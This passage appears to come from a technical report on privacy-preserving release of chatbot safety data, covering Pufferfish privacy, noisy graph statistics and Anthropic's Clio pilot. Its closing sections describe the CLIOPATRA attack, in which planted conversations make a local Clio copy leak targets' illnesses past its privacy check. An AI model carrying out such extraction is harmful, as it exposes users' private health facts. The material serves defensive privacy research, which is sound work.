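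The company can check whether the attacker would have learned the same thing if it had left out the whole linked group. If so, he has used a general finding, like the one about smoking, which is what research is meant to produce. If not, publishing the group's data caused the disclosure, and the company should count it as part of the risk.

### Pufferfish privacy and its price

Kifer and Machanavajjhala proposed a more general definition, called Pufferfish privacy, that takes dependence into account. The company first lists the secrets it wants to protect, such as whether an account has a label. It then lists the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, such as "has the label" and "does not have the label". Finally, it specifies a set of probability distributions that describe how the data might have arisen, including how records depend on each other. A release procedure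 M meets the definition if, for each pair of secrets s and s′, every possible output y and every distribution in the set,

Pr[M(D) = y | s] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D) = y | s′],

and the reverse. Here D is random, because the attacker does not know the rest of the data. The formula therefore limits inference about the secret itself, not just the effect of changing one recorded edge.

For the three-person team, the company could include distributions in which all or none of the accounts have the label. Randomized response with ε = 1 for each edge would then give Pufferfish privacy with ε = 3, if these accounts have no links to others. Lowering ε for each edge from 3 to 1 raises the typical error from 23 accounts to 96 for a label that 200 of 10,000 accounts have.

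Protection takes much more noise when many edges depend on each other. Shafieinejad and colleagues tried Pufferfish privacy on their e-mail graph, where one edge could have 1,883 edges in its neighbourhood. They estimated how much noise it would take to hide a word on one edge along with its effect on neighbouring edges. Depending on what they assumed about the attacker, this was between 558 and 960 times as much as for edge privacy. It was 1,883 times as much if they treated the whole neighbourhood as fully linked.

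In one test, they published as many of the words and word pairs in the e-mails as they could under each definition. They used ε = 100, which is far too high to guarantee much privacy.

| Protection | Noise compared with edge privacy | Words and word pairs published |
|---|---|---|
| Edge privacy | 1 | 24,815 |
| Pufferfish, least informed attacker | 558 | 229 |
| Pufferfish, best informed attacker | 960 | 117 |
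| Group privacy for the whole neighbourhood | 1,883 | 42 |

Pufferfish privacy preserved more than group privacy but far less than edge privacy. Shafieinejad and colleagues also assumed that an edge depends directly only on edges that share a person with it, which they acknowledge is an approximation.

The amount of noise needed can also be hard to calculate. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) introduced the first method that works for any version of the definition, but *Attribute Privacy* (2020) calls that method's calculations typically infeasible. A faster method requires knowing which values directly influence others. Adding the privacy losses from separate releases also doesn't always give the total under Pufferfish, so a company that publishes data every quarter may not be able to calculate its total loss.

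Liu and colleagues proposed a simpler fix, which adds more noise when pairs of records depend more strongly on each other. It assumes that the company knows the exact strength of this dependence, which Rutter and colleagues note is difficult to estimate without an explicit model. Mittal says the guarantee still holds if the company overestimates the dependence.

The amount of noise needed also depends on how the records are linked. *Dependent Differential Privacy for Correlated Data* considers records in a chain, where each depends directly only on the one before, much like a series of continued conversations. For some totals, the noise its method adds does not grow with the length of the chain, unlike the noise in Liu and colleagues' method.

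Whichever method the company uses, the protection depends on its assumptions about the links. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* shows that the extra privacy loss is small if the attacker's beliefs are close to one of the distributions in the company's set. But if the company doesn't know that three accounts belong to one team, its set may not contain a distribution close to the attacker's beliefs.

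### Finding and limiting dependence before a release

The company should start by looking for links in its own records. It can remove many of them before adding noise:

| Link | Where to look | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Continued conversations | Pasted summaries and repeated files | Treat the series as one conversation |
| Shared chats | Records of who opened the link | Label the copied messages only on the original account |
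| Colleagues | Shared workspaces and documents | Sample one account per workspace |
| Coordinated accounts | Shared payment details and identical prompts | Sample one account per group |
| People described by others | Labels about relatives, partners or colleagues | Leave out the label or add more noise |

Staff should fix these rules in advance and apply them without looking at which accounts have sensitive labels. Otherwise, an account's absence from the release could reveal something about it.

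A random sample rarely includes two people from the same small team, just as it rarely includes two accounts belonging to one person. In a sample of 10,000 from 10 million accounts, a sampled member of a team of twenty has about a 2% chance of having a teammate in the sample too. But an employer with 50,000 accounts would have about 50 in the sample. Taking one account per workspace prevents this overlap but leaves people at large employers underrepresented. The company should publish the rule so that researchers can allow for it.

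The company needs to estimate how strong the remaining links are. It can use public collections of conversations, much as Jayawardana and colleagues used a separate set of photographs. Public conversations may not include workplace teams or families, so the company should try a range of strengths. Any measurement of dependence in the private logs needs its own noise and counts towards the total privacy loss.

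The company can then calculate the leakage for each linked group. For every pattern of edges it might release, it computes how likely that release is if a given account has the label and how likely it is if the account lacks it. Each figure is an average over the true patterns that fit that case, weighted by their probability. The privacy loss for that edge is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two figures, in either direction. This calculation includes combinations that checking pairs separately would miss. Ten linked edges have 1,024 true patterns and 1,024 possible releases, so a computer can check them all quickly. For larger groups, or when the company cannot estimate the dependence, it can use kε, which covers any dependence among k edges that have no links to the rest of the graph.

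The company should also attack a test release made from public or invented data with similar links. One simulated attacker sees only the target's own edge, another sees the whole release, and a third sees a release without the target or anyone linked to them. If the second does much better than the first, other edges reveal information about the target. If the second also does much better than the third, that information comes from the linked group rather than general patterns. A real attacker who knows about links the company missed may still do better.

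If the calculated loss is above the company's limit, the company can drop a label, sample fewer linked accounts or lower ε. To stay within a limit of 3, a group of ten fully linked edges needs ε = 0.3 for each edge, which means flipping 43% of the values. The company should publish the limit for linked edges, and the largest group it covers, next to the limit for one edge. Users would learn more from "ε = 1 for one edge, and 3 for up to three linked edges" than from ε = 1 alone.

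## Estimating safety findings from noisy data

The noisy graph has far too many edges because randomized response adds many false ones. A researcher can still estimate how many accounts really have a label because she knows the flip probability. The estimates are good for common labels in large releases, but poor for rare harms and for most patterns of connection between accounts.

### Correcting a count

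Warner's correction for shares also works for counts. Multiplying both sides of it by N, the number of accounts in the release, gives

corrected count = (observed − Nπ) ÷ (1 − 2π).

At ε = 3, the release shows about 565 of 10,000 accounts with the self-harm label. Subtracting the 474 that the noise would produce if nobody had the label, then dividing by 0.905, gives the true count of about 100.

The variance is also simple. Each released value adds π(1 − π) to the variance of the observed number, whether or not the edge exists. Dividing by 1 − 2π divides the variance by its square, so

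variance = Nπ(1 − π) ÷ (1 − 2π)² = N × e^ε ÷ (e^ε − 1)².

The true count does not appear in this formula, so a researcher can calculate the standard error before seeing any data. It is the same whether half the accounts have a label or none do. With 10,000 accounts, it is 96 at ε = 1 and 23 at ε = 3. A 95% confidence interval for the self-harm label would typically run from 54 to 146 accounts at ε = 3. At ε = 1 it would run from −88 to 288, so the researcher could not rule out zero.

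These figures cover only the noise. To draw conclusions about all users, the researcher must also account for chance differences in which accounts the company sampled. Evans, King and colleagues, in *Differentially private survey research*, give a variance that includes both sources of error. They regard larger standard errors as the main drawback of privacy protection, which larger samples can offset. For a label that half of all users have, the sampling error in a release of 10,000 is 50 accounts, more than the noise adds at ε = 3. For rare labels, nearly all the error comes from the noise.

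If the company has published its classifier's error rates, the researcher should correct for the noise first and then for the classifier's errors. The second correction also increases the standard error. At ε = 3, it rises from 23 to 26 for a classifier that finds 90% of real cases and wrongly labels 1% of other accounts.

### When a harm is too rare to see

Suppose a harm affects 20 of the 10,000 accounts, or 0.2%. At ε = 3, the release would show the harm's label on about 492 accounts, compared with 474 if no accounts were affected, and chance typically moves either count by 21. At ε = 1, the counts would be 2,699 and 2,689, with typical variation of 44.

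The corrected count would be negative 20% of the time at ε = 3 and 42% at ε = 1. Researchers should keep the negative counts, as Facebook did, because replacing them with zero at ε = 1 would raise the average estimate from 20 accounts to about 49.

*Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (De Fondeville, 2026) treats privacy noise as another source of uncertainty with known properties, and measures how much it reduces statistical power, the chance that a test detects an effect that exists. In this example, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the harm only 21% of the time at ε = 3 and 8% of the time at ε = 1. To be detected 80% of the time, a label would have to belong to about 58 accounts at ε = 3 or 239 at ε = 1. A researcher who ran the same test on 200 labels that no account had would get about ten false alarms.

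A larger release helps, but rare harms need enormous ones. If a share s of users has a label, the number of accounts needed for a standard error of 10% of s is

n = [s(1 − s) + e^ε ÷ (e^ε − 1)²] ÷ (0.1s)².

| Share with the label | Accounts needed without noise | At ε = 3 | At ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 1,450 | 10,100 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 65,000 | 931,000 |
| 0.2% | 49,900 | 1.4 million | 23 million |
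| 0.02% | 500,000 | 138 million | 2.3 billion |

If a label is half as common, estimating its share with the same relative precision takes about twice as many accounts without noise and about four times as many with it, because the error from the noise stays the same size while the share halves. These account counts put the estimate within 10% of the true share about two-thirds of the time. To get that close 95% of the time for the 0.2% harm, the company would have to release 5.5 million accounts at ε = 3 or 89 million at ε = 1.

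### Relations between labels

Safety researchers also want to know which labels occur together. *Triangle Counting with Local Edge Differential Privacy* (Eden, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a form of the correction that makes this easy to estimate. This form replaces each released value with a number that averages 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it does not. At ε = 3, a released edge becomes 1.052 and a released non-edge becomes −0.052.

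To estimate how many accounts have two labels, a researcher can multiply the two numbers for each account and add up the products. The company flips each edge independently, so a product averages 1 if both edges exist and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 accounts have the self-harm label, 200 have "received a refusal", and 20 have both. The estimate of 20 is typically off by 7 accounts at ε = 3 and by 94 at ε = 1. At ε = 3, the estimate is more accurate than the count for either label alone, because only about one account in 440 gets both labels by mistake.

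Comparing groups without correcting for the noise gives misleading answers. Suppose 60% of accounts with the self-harm label use the chatbot heavily at night, compared with 20% of other accounts. At ε = 3, only 95 of the 565 accounts released with the label really have it, so about 27% of the 565 are heavy night-time users. The gap appears to be about 7 percentage points instead of 40.

Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation." Meta warns users of the Facebook link data that noise can also exaggerate effects or reverse their signs, and that ignoring the noise is usually a mistake. Reversals can happen when a model contains several related variables, because the estimated effect of a variable measured without noise can include part of the effect of a noisy one.

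Evans and King corrected analyses of the Facebook data by adapting methods for ordinary measurement error. In the simplest regression, the slope is the covariance between the predictor and the outcome, divided by the variance of the predictor. Noise in the predictor leaves the covariance unchanged on average but increases the variance, which moves the slope toward zero. Since Facebook published the amount of noise, researchers can subtract the noise variance from the predictor's variance before dividing.

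Facebook's *Statistical modeling using svinfer* shows how to correct for noise in a regression that predicts shares from likes. The user enters 22² as the noise variance for likes. If the true numbers of likes had a standard deviation of 44, an uncorrected slope would be 20% too small, since 44² ÷ (44² + 22²) is 0.8. Svinfer is Facebook's Python version of PrivacyUnbiased, which Evans and King wrote for R. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases, II* (Evans and King, 2020) extended the approach to proportions and weighted averages.

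The same subtraction works for randomized response once each value is replaced by its new number, but rare labels make it unstable. If 1% of accounts have a label, its true variance is 0.0099. At ε = 1, the noise adds 0.921, so the researcher must subtract 0.921 from about 0.931 and divide by the remainder. With 10,000 accounts, the error in the remainder is about as large as the remainder, so the slope could take almost any value. At ε = 3, the error is about a quarter of the remainder.

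### False edges and the shape of a network

Noise distorts findings more when they concern connections among accounts. A graph of 10,000 accounts, each of which has opened or shared chats with ten others, has 50,000 edges. At ε = 3, the released graph has about 2.4 million edges, 98% of them false. Each account appears to have about 483 contacts instead of ten.

In the true graph, no account can reach more than 100 others in two steps. In the released graph, any two accounts share about 23 contacts, so almost every account is within two steps of every other. A researcher who tried to trace how a jailbreak spread from user to user would find short paths between almost any two users.

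Triangles, in which three accounts are all connected to each other, are a common measure of how tightly knit a network is. At ε = 3, the noise would create about 18 million triangles among 10,000 accounts even if no two of them had ever been in contact. Researchers can correct the total by multiplying three of the rescaled values instead of two. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Private Subgraph Counting via Noisy Adjacency Matrix and Differential Privacy*, worked out the exact variance of the result:

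σ²B + σ⁴(n − 2)m + σ⁶n(n − 1)(n − 2) ÷ 6.

Here n is the number of accounts, m is the number of edges, and σ² is e^ε ÷ (e^ε − 1)², the variance of one rescaled value. B is the sum, over all pairs of accounts, of the squared number of contacts the pair shares.

The last term is present even if the graph has no edges. For 10,000 accounts, it alone gives a standard error of about 5,300 triangles at ε = 3 and 361,000 at ε = 1. If the true graph had 15,000 triangles, a researcher could estimate the total to within about 36% at ε = 3 and would learn nothing useful at ε = 1.

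This problem gets worse as the release grows, unlike the error for a single label. If accounts keep the same number of contacts and the network stays equally tightly knit, the number of triangles grows in proportion to the number of accounts, n, but the error grows with n^1.5. With a million accounts at ε = 3, there would be 1.5 million triangles, and the estimated count would have a standard error of 5.3 million.

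A total triangle count can also miss a group that a targeted search would find. Twenty accounts that are all connected to each other form 1,140 triangles, too few to stand out when the count has an error of 5,300. But at ε = 3 the release keeps about 181 of their 190 edges, while 20 unconnected accounts would appear to have about nine, and a group that dense is unlikely to arise by chance.

At ε = 1, a fully connected group of 20 accounts would show about 139 edges, compared with about 51 for an unconnected group of the same size. This difference is strong evidence if a researcher already suspects those 20 accounts, but it does not help her find them. There are about 4 × 10^61 possible groups of 20 among 10,000 accounts, and about 10^22 of those would be expected to look as dense by chance.

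The graph of accounts and labels gives a similar result. Suppose one person runs 50 accounts from a script, so all 50 have the same four labels, and each label appears on 2% of other accounts. At ε = 3, about 41 of the 50 would show all four labels, and probably no other account would. At ε = 1, about 14 would, along with 60 unrelated accounts.

Even at ε = 3, coordinated groups are visible only if the company releases them whole. In a random sample of 10,000 from 10 million accounts, the chance that all three accounts in a triangle are included is one in a billion, and most groups of 50 contribute no accounts. Sampling one account per coordinated group deliberately removes the pattern to limit what linked accounts reveal about each other, so the same release cannot be used for research on coordination.

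### Lower bounds and newer methods

A better analysis of the same noisy graph would not solve the problem in general. Eden and colleagues proved that when ε is below 1/20, there are graphs for which every one-round method has an error proportional to at least n². A one-round method adds noise to each account's list of contacts once and never consults the true lists again. Randomized response is such a method, so the limit applies to any analysis of the release.

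The proof encodes a secret table of yes-or-no values in part of a graph, adds noise to that part, and attaches many different sets of extra edges to it. If the triangle counts for all the resulting graphs were accurate enough, someone could combine them to recover most of the table, which differential privacy rules out.

The bound is for the worst graphs, and most social networks are sparser. For randomized response, Eden and colleagues found that the variance grows with C₄ ÷ ε² + n³ ÷ ε⁶, where C₄ is the number of rings of four accounts. When such rings are rare, the error is closer to n^1.5 than n². They also proved that on some graphs, even methods with several rounds have an error of at least order n^1.5 ÷ ε.

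The most accurate newer methods use a second round. In one by Guo and colleagues, each account uses the noisy graph to look up the values between pairs of its own true contacts, so two sides of each triangle are exact and only the third is noisy. The account then adds Laplace noise to its total and reports the result. In tests on two real graphs, the group's two-round methods had smaller relative errors than every earlier method tested.

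For the example with 15,000 triangles, their formulas suggest that two rounds would give a standard error of about 3,000, compared with 32,000 for one round. This assumes a total ε of 2 and a known limit of 20 contacts per account. Guo and colleagues also showed that the relative error need not grow with the network if its average number of contacts and its clustering stay the same.

*Practical and Accurate Local Edge Differentially Private Graph Algorithms* (2025) similarly combines noisy edges with a second addition of noise, but orders the accounts so that each examines fewer contacts. *Privacy-preserving Triangle Counting in Directed Graphs*, by Wei, Liu and colleagues, adapts the two-round approach to connections with a direction, such as one user opening another's shared chat. It counts loops, where A leads to B, B to C and C back to A, separately from triangles where A leads to B and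 C, and B leads to C.

All these methods return to the true data after releasing the noisy graph, which adds to the privacy loss. The company also has to run the second round for each new question, even though the main reason for releasing a graph was to let researchers ask questions without going back to the company.

*Degree-Preserving Randomized Response for Graph Neural Networks under Local Differential Privacy* (Hidano and Murakami, 2022) describes a one-round method that tries to preserve each account's number of contacts. The method uses part of ε for a noisy count of each account's contacts and the rest for randomized response. It then deletes released edges at random until the account has roughly the right number. Hidano and Murakami tested the method by training neural networks to classify whole social graphs. On three datasets at ε = 1, the networks' accuracy was within about 0.1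 of their accuracy without noise, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The method also cuts the memory needed for a network of three million users from about a terabyte under ordinary randomized response to about 30 megabytes. But deleting edges at random does not make the remaining ones more likely to be true. In the graph with ten contacts per account, only about 0.3% of edges released at ε = 1 are true, so nearly all of the ten edges left per account would be false. Hidano and Murakami note that the number of contacts helps distinguish types of graph, which may explain the good results. A researcher could use such a release to study how many contacts people have, but not who those contacts are.

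### Fitting a model to the Enron e-mails

A researcher can fit a model of how the whole network formed instead of correcting one count at a time. Karwa and colleagues tested this on their Enron data, a network of 156 people with 1,310 edges. An edge ran from one person to another if the first had sent the second enough e-mail, with messages to many recipients counting for less.

They used an exponential random graph model, which gives every possible network x a probability:

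P(x) = exp(θ₁g₁(x) + θ₂g₂(x) + …) ÷ c.

Each g is a feature of the network, such as its number of edges or the number of pairs who write to each other. Each θ is a coefficient that the researcher estimates, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the rest of the network held fixed, if an extra edge increases a feature by 1, the odds of that edge are multiplied by e^θ. The coefficient for mutuality in the original data was 4.65, so a link from Ann to Bob multiplied the odds of a link from Bob to Ann by about 105.

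Karwa and colleagues made 20 noisy copies of the network at each noise level. With a flip probability of 2%, which corresponds to ε = 3.89, the noise adds about 457 false edges and keeps about 1,284 true ones, so more than a quarter of the released edges are false. Few false edges are matched by an edge in the other direction, so people appear to reply to each other less than they do.

To correct for this, Karwa and colleagues treated the true network as missing data. For any set of coefficients, the probability of the released network y is a sum over every true network that could have produced it:

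P(y) = Σ P(x) × P(y given x).

The first factor comes from the model and the second from the known flip probability. At a flip probability of 2%, each extra disagreement between x and y divides the second factor by 49. There are far too many possible networks to sum over, so a computer draws two random samples. One contains networks typical of the model, and the other contains networks plausible given both the model and the release. The computer adjusts the coefficients until the features have the same average in both samples. This takes about twice the computing of fitting the model to the original data.

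The results look encouraging for the median run, chosen by how close the whole fitted model was to the original. The mutuality coefficient was 3.07 when the analysis ignored the noise and 4.51 when it modelled the noise. These coefficients multiply the odds by about 22 and 91, compared with 105 in the original model.

Across all 20 runs, the picture is much less reassuring:

| Mutuality in the Enron data | Original | Noise ignored | Noise modelled |
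|---|---|---|---|
| Median run | 4.65 | 3.07 | 4.51 |
| Mean of 20 runs | – | 3.12 | 3.34 |
| Mean squared error | – | 2.37 | 45.73 |

A mean squared error of 45.73 corresponds to a typical error of nearly 7, which is larger than the coefficient itself. Karwa and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the extra uncertainty from the noise. But the median run had a standard error of only 0.165, so ordinary uncertainty does not seem to account for the difference. One failed run that missed by about 30 would be enough to produce that difference. A researcher with a single release would not know whether her run had failed, so she should repeat the fit from several starting points and check that the answers agree.

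Modelling the noise brought the fitted network closer to the original overall, but it gave a smaller mean squared error than ignoring the noise for only two of the 13 coefficients. For the tendency of people in the legal department to write to each other, the original coefficient was 1.50. Ignoring the noise gave an average estimate of 1.42, and modelling it gave 1.16.

In the median run, mutuality, contact among senior employees, and contact within the legal and trading departments remained statistically significant, but patterns of e-mail between senior and junior staff, among men, and within the remaining departments did not. The difference in how often men wrote to women also lost significance, although it had been one of the strongest effects in the original, significant at the 0.1% level. Ignoring the noise instead produced a false finding that women were especially likely to write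 to each other.

The method did better on the law firm network, where 36 lawyers had 115 working ties. One coefficient measured whether lawyers who shared a colleague tended to work together, and it was 1.48 in the original data. With 2% noise, the estimate averaged 1.52 when the analysis modelled the noise and 0.89 when it did not. Modelling the noise also reduced the mean squared error from 0.42 to 0.20. This network is much denser than Enron's, so only about 8% of its released ties would be false.

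Chatbot networks are likely to be much sparser. In the graph of 10,000 accounts with ten contacts each, the same 2% flip probability would make 95% of released edges false. Eden and colleagues also note that an earlier version of this work included experiments but no theoretical analysis of its error. The Enron results therefore give little reason to expect a good fit for a large, sparse chatbot network, especially at ε = 1.

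Karwa and colleagues see noisy networks mainly as a way to explore data and decide whether to seek access to the original. They do not recommend using these networks for publication-quality analysis, although they think some may be good enough.

### Which safety questions survive

Questions about common behaviour in a large release survive best. The following table assumes a million accounts, or a million conversations for the refusal rate, and gives the typical error from noise alone:

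| Question | True answer | Error at ε = 3 | Error at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many accounts asked about self-harm? | 10,000 | 235 | 960 |
| How many accounts have both of two labels, each on 10,000 accounts? | 2,000 | 64 | 931 |
| How often did the system refuse in conversations about self-harm? | 60% | 1.5 points | 11 points |
| How many accounts experienced a 0.2% harm? | 2,000 | 235 | 960 |
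| How many accounts experienced a harm that affects one in 50,000? | 20 | 235 | 960 |

The refusal rate estimate assumes that 1% of conversations concern self-harm and that the system refuses in 5% of all conversations. Researchers could tell at ε = 3, but not at ε = 1, if a new version refused in 50% of self-harm conversations instead of 60%. The ε here describes the protection of one label on one conversation, so someone who discussed self-harm many times would have much weaker protection.

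Researchers could also compare countries or months if the company published a separate release for each and each release had enough accounts. They could test whether a known group of accounts was unusually closely connected, provided the company had not split the group up. They could not reliably trace a jailbreak from user to user or follow one person's growing dependence on a chatbot.

Some of the most serious safety questions concern a single event, such as whether a chatbot ever gave someone working instructions for a biological weapon. Edge privacy is designed to hide any single edge, including one that records such a conversation. That conversation would raise the expected number of released edges for its label by less than one, while chance would move that number by hundreds in a release of a million.

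## Choosing between a noisy release and other forms of access

Other forms of access let researchers answer some of the questions that they can't answer from a randomized release. A company can add noise to totals instead of records, publish summaries of topics, let approved researchers read transcripts, or help users donate their own histories. These options differ in who sees users' data and in what researchers can ask.

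### Noise on totals

If researchers mainly want counts, a company should consider central noise first. Suppose it keeps at most four labels per account and publishes how many accounts have each of the 200 labels. Adding or removing one account then changes at most four counts, each by 1.

With Laplace noise of scale b, the probability of adding an amount x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). Changing one true total by 1 alters the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^(1/b). Changing four totals by 1 each alters the probability of any set of published figures by a factor of at most e^(4/b). With b = 4, the limit for four totals is e, so the 200 totals together have a user-level ε of 1. Each total has a standard error of b√2, or about 5.7 accounts.

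A published total would be within 12 of the truth 95% of the time, and the largest of the 200 errors would typically be about 24. To limit the privacy loss between a four-label row and an empty one to 1, randomized response would need ε = 0.25 for each label. Its standard error would then be about 399 accounts in a release of 10,000 and about 3,990 in a release of a million, while the standard error of the noisy totals would still be 5.7.

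Researchers could therefore measure much rarer harms. If a harm affects one account in 50,000, a million accounts contain about 20 cases. With central noise, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect them 97% of the time. A single case would remain hidden, because it changes the total by only 1.

Capping the number of labels per account discards data from heavy users, but the cap can be higher with central noise. With a cap of 20, each total would have a standard error of 28 accounts. The company could also publish how often labels occur together. An account with four labels has six pairs of labels, so adding noise of scale 6 to each of the 19,900 possible pair counts would give ε = 1 and a standard error of 8.5 accounts. Publishing the totals for single labels as well would bring the combined ε to 2.

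Totals also contain no rows, so nobody can search them for a colleague's account. The guarantee covers whether an account was in the data at all, which randomized response does not hide.

### What the company and researchers have to accept

Users have to trust the company with the true data under either method, but central noise requires more work from the company after the first release. It has to keep the true table available for new questions, work out how far one user can change each answer, and track the total privacy loss. To publish ten rounds of totals within an overall ε of 1, the company could allot only 0.1 to each, which would raise the standard error to 57. Even so, the totals would become as inaccurate as a randomized release with the same limit per row only after about 70 rounds for 10,000 accounts, or about 700 rounds for a million.

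If the company keeps the rows and answers questions about them, researchers depend on it for every new analysis. When it refuses one, they may not know whether it is protecting users or avoiding an embarrassing result. An independent body could hold the data and answer the questions instead, but users would then have to trust a second organization with their conversations.

Central noise also loses much of its advantage when researchers study connections between accounts. In a graph of 10,000 accounts, a single edge can complete as many as 9,998 triangles, and plain Laplace noise has to be large enough to hide all of them. At an edge-level ε of 3, the triangle count would have a standard error of about 4,700, only slightly lower than the 5,300 or more from randomized response. More sophisticated methods can reduce the error, but someone has to design one for each statistic.

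### Finding topics nobody listed in advance

Noisy totals and randomized graphs both require a list of labels, so neither can reveal a use of chatbots that nobody expected. *Urania* describes a system, built by Google researchers, that looks for topics in the conversations themselves.

A language model first summarizes each conversation in a sentence, and a second model turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that similar conversations end up close together. A differentially private algorithm chooses centres for groups of similar conversations. The system adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups whose noisy size is too small. It samples conversations from the remaining groups and has a language model pick up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. It then adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. A language model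 writes a description of each group from those keywords alone, so this step cannot reveal anything more about the conversations.

The ε values of these steps add up. The strictest test used ε = 2 for the grouping and ε = 1 each for the group sizes, the keyword counts and the choice of the keyword list, for a total of 5. The resulting privacy guarantee covers only one conversation, and the researchers leave user-level privacy as an open problem.

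The researchers tried the system on a public collection of a million chatbot conversations and compared its topics with those from a similar system without noise. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.72 at a total ε of 17 to 0.08 at a total ε of 5, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Lowering the total ε from 17 to 14 removed only 11% of the groups but reduced the overlap by 36%. The researchers suspect that the private grouping systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which. If it leaves out the rare ones, the system is poorly suited to finding unexpected harms.

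A language model preferred the private descriptions 62% to 70% of the time, but this is weak evidence of quality because it gave both kinds an average score below 1.4 out of 5. When one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the system without noise filed the conversation under Russian language support, while the private system filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

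The researchers also tested whether the descriptions revealed the presence of one sensitive conversation among 100. They scored the test by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random case with the conversation above a random case without it, so 0.5 means guessing. The private system scored 0.53, even at a total ε of 21, and the system without noise scored 0.58. Since the test barely worked even without noise, it shows little about how much the noise helps.

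### Anthropic's pilot

Anthropic's 2026 pilot used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, which produces richer descriptions but has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Three outside groups took part, each studying about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

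The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance the user wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The system counted the answers to multiple-choice questions and grouped open-ended answers by similarity. Claude then described each group. The researchers received only the counts and descriptions, not the conversations.

The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The Oxford group's early results linked pushback from users to refusals and disagreement from Claude. METR's early results suggested that newer models save programmers more time.

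According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), contracts let the company review the groups' work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, confidential business information and accuracy. The groups could publish findings that reflected badly on Anthropic. But the company chose the groups, all of which it already knew, and had the final say on which data to share.

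Anthropic shared most of the categories about misuse but removed or edited those that described how users got around its safeguards. These categories made up less than 5% of the conversations in each study. Withholding them may well be sensible, but it prevented outsiders from studying some of the behaviour that most concerns safety researchers.

Anthropic also warns against using the open-ended groups to measure how common harms are. A question that asks for a problem in every conversation will produce one even when nothing went wrong. The instructions for naming groups favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, so a label can sound worse than the typical conversation in its group. Two runs on the same data can also produce different groups. The company recommends multiple-choice questions for measuring prevalence.

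Poorly worded questions were hard to spot because nobody could read the conversations. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions worked there but gave misleading categories on Claude conversations, which include less casual and creative use. Anthropic withdrew one question's results from the Oxford data because it strongly suspected this kind of error. Anthropic describes the pilot as slow and resource-intensive, and has not decided how far it can expand the programme.

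The multiple-choice counts could have a formal privacy guarantee with little loss of accuracy. An answer given to 1% of 250,000 conversations has a count of 2,500. If each user contributed at most ten conversations, adding Laplace noise to the counts for one question could provide a user-level ε of 1 with a standard error of about 14 per count. The noise would also prevent people from working out small counts by elimination. In one of Anthropic's examples, a report on 100 conversations shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium frustration, which reveals that exactly one had high frustration.

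### How well summaries protect users

Anthropic gave the pilot's results to specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users or extract private facts. They did not re-identify anyone, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because its description contained distinctive phrases. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, since nobody could tell who had used the project, but plans to require more users per group.

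The company's threat model, a description of the attacks it wants to prevent, includes naming a user and learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, members of a small group or an organization. It assumes that an attacker knows how the system works and can use anything publicly available, including the most capable AI models. The attacker is an outsider who works only from published results.

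Anthropic does not think combining results from several studies is an effective way to identify people, because each study uses its own random sample and period. It says it "would revisit this" if it ran several studies on one sample or supported longitudinal research, which follows the same people over time. A study of growing dependence on chatbots would need this kind of research. Without a formal privacy guarantee, the company would have to assess each new combination of results separately.

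Much of the protection comes from dropping small groups and removing identifying details. Mehta (2026) tested both safeguards in *CanaryBench* on 3,000 invented conversations, many with planted e-mail addresses and similar details. When the summaries included quotes from conversations, they revealed at least one planted detail in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per group and deleting text that looked like an identifier reduced this to zero, but also removed 41% of all groups. The deletion step searched for the same patterns that Mehta had planted, so the test does not show that it would catch unusual descriptions of a person.

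A deliberate attack is harder to stop. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could extract someone's secret by adding specially written conversations to the data before the analysis. They attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. The data combined 1,000 real conversations from WildChat with invented medical conversations, which were the targets. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the illness.

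With the most vulnerable family of language models, the attack recovered the illness from up to 65% of the target conversations, and its answers were almost always right. Guessing from the known details alone was right 22% of the time. With Claude models, the attack gave an answer for only 17% of targets, but every answer was correct. Clio's automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries from which a version of the attack extracted an illness.

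Larger datasets were safer. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack on Claude models succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. These results show that several informal safeguards can fail together. They do not show that the pilot exposed anyone, because it used still larger samples, drawn at random from a much larger volume of conversations.

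Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publication. They say the company acknowledged the overall risk, questioned whether such an attacker was realistic, and described possible defences, including better filtering of sensitive details and tighter access to the system.

In its threat model, Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because an attacker would not know the research question or sampling period in advance, and the conversations would have to be randomly sampled and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design, and that malicious users already send chatbots very large numbers of messages. Their first point exposes a gap in the threat model, which covers outsiders who plant conversations and researchers who design a malicious study, but not researchers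 who plant conversations themselves. Random sampling would still make the attack difficult for such a researcher.

In tests against the system from *Urania*, which adds formal noise, between 15% and 51% of the attack's answers were correct at ε = 25, depending on the model, and between 58% and 100% at ε = 50. Against Clio, 100% were correct. Both values of ε are far too high for a meaningful guarantee, but stronger noise would have made the summaries less useful.

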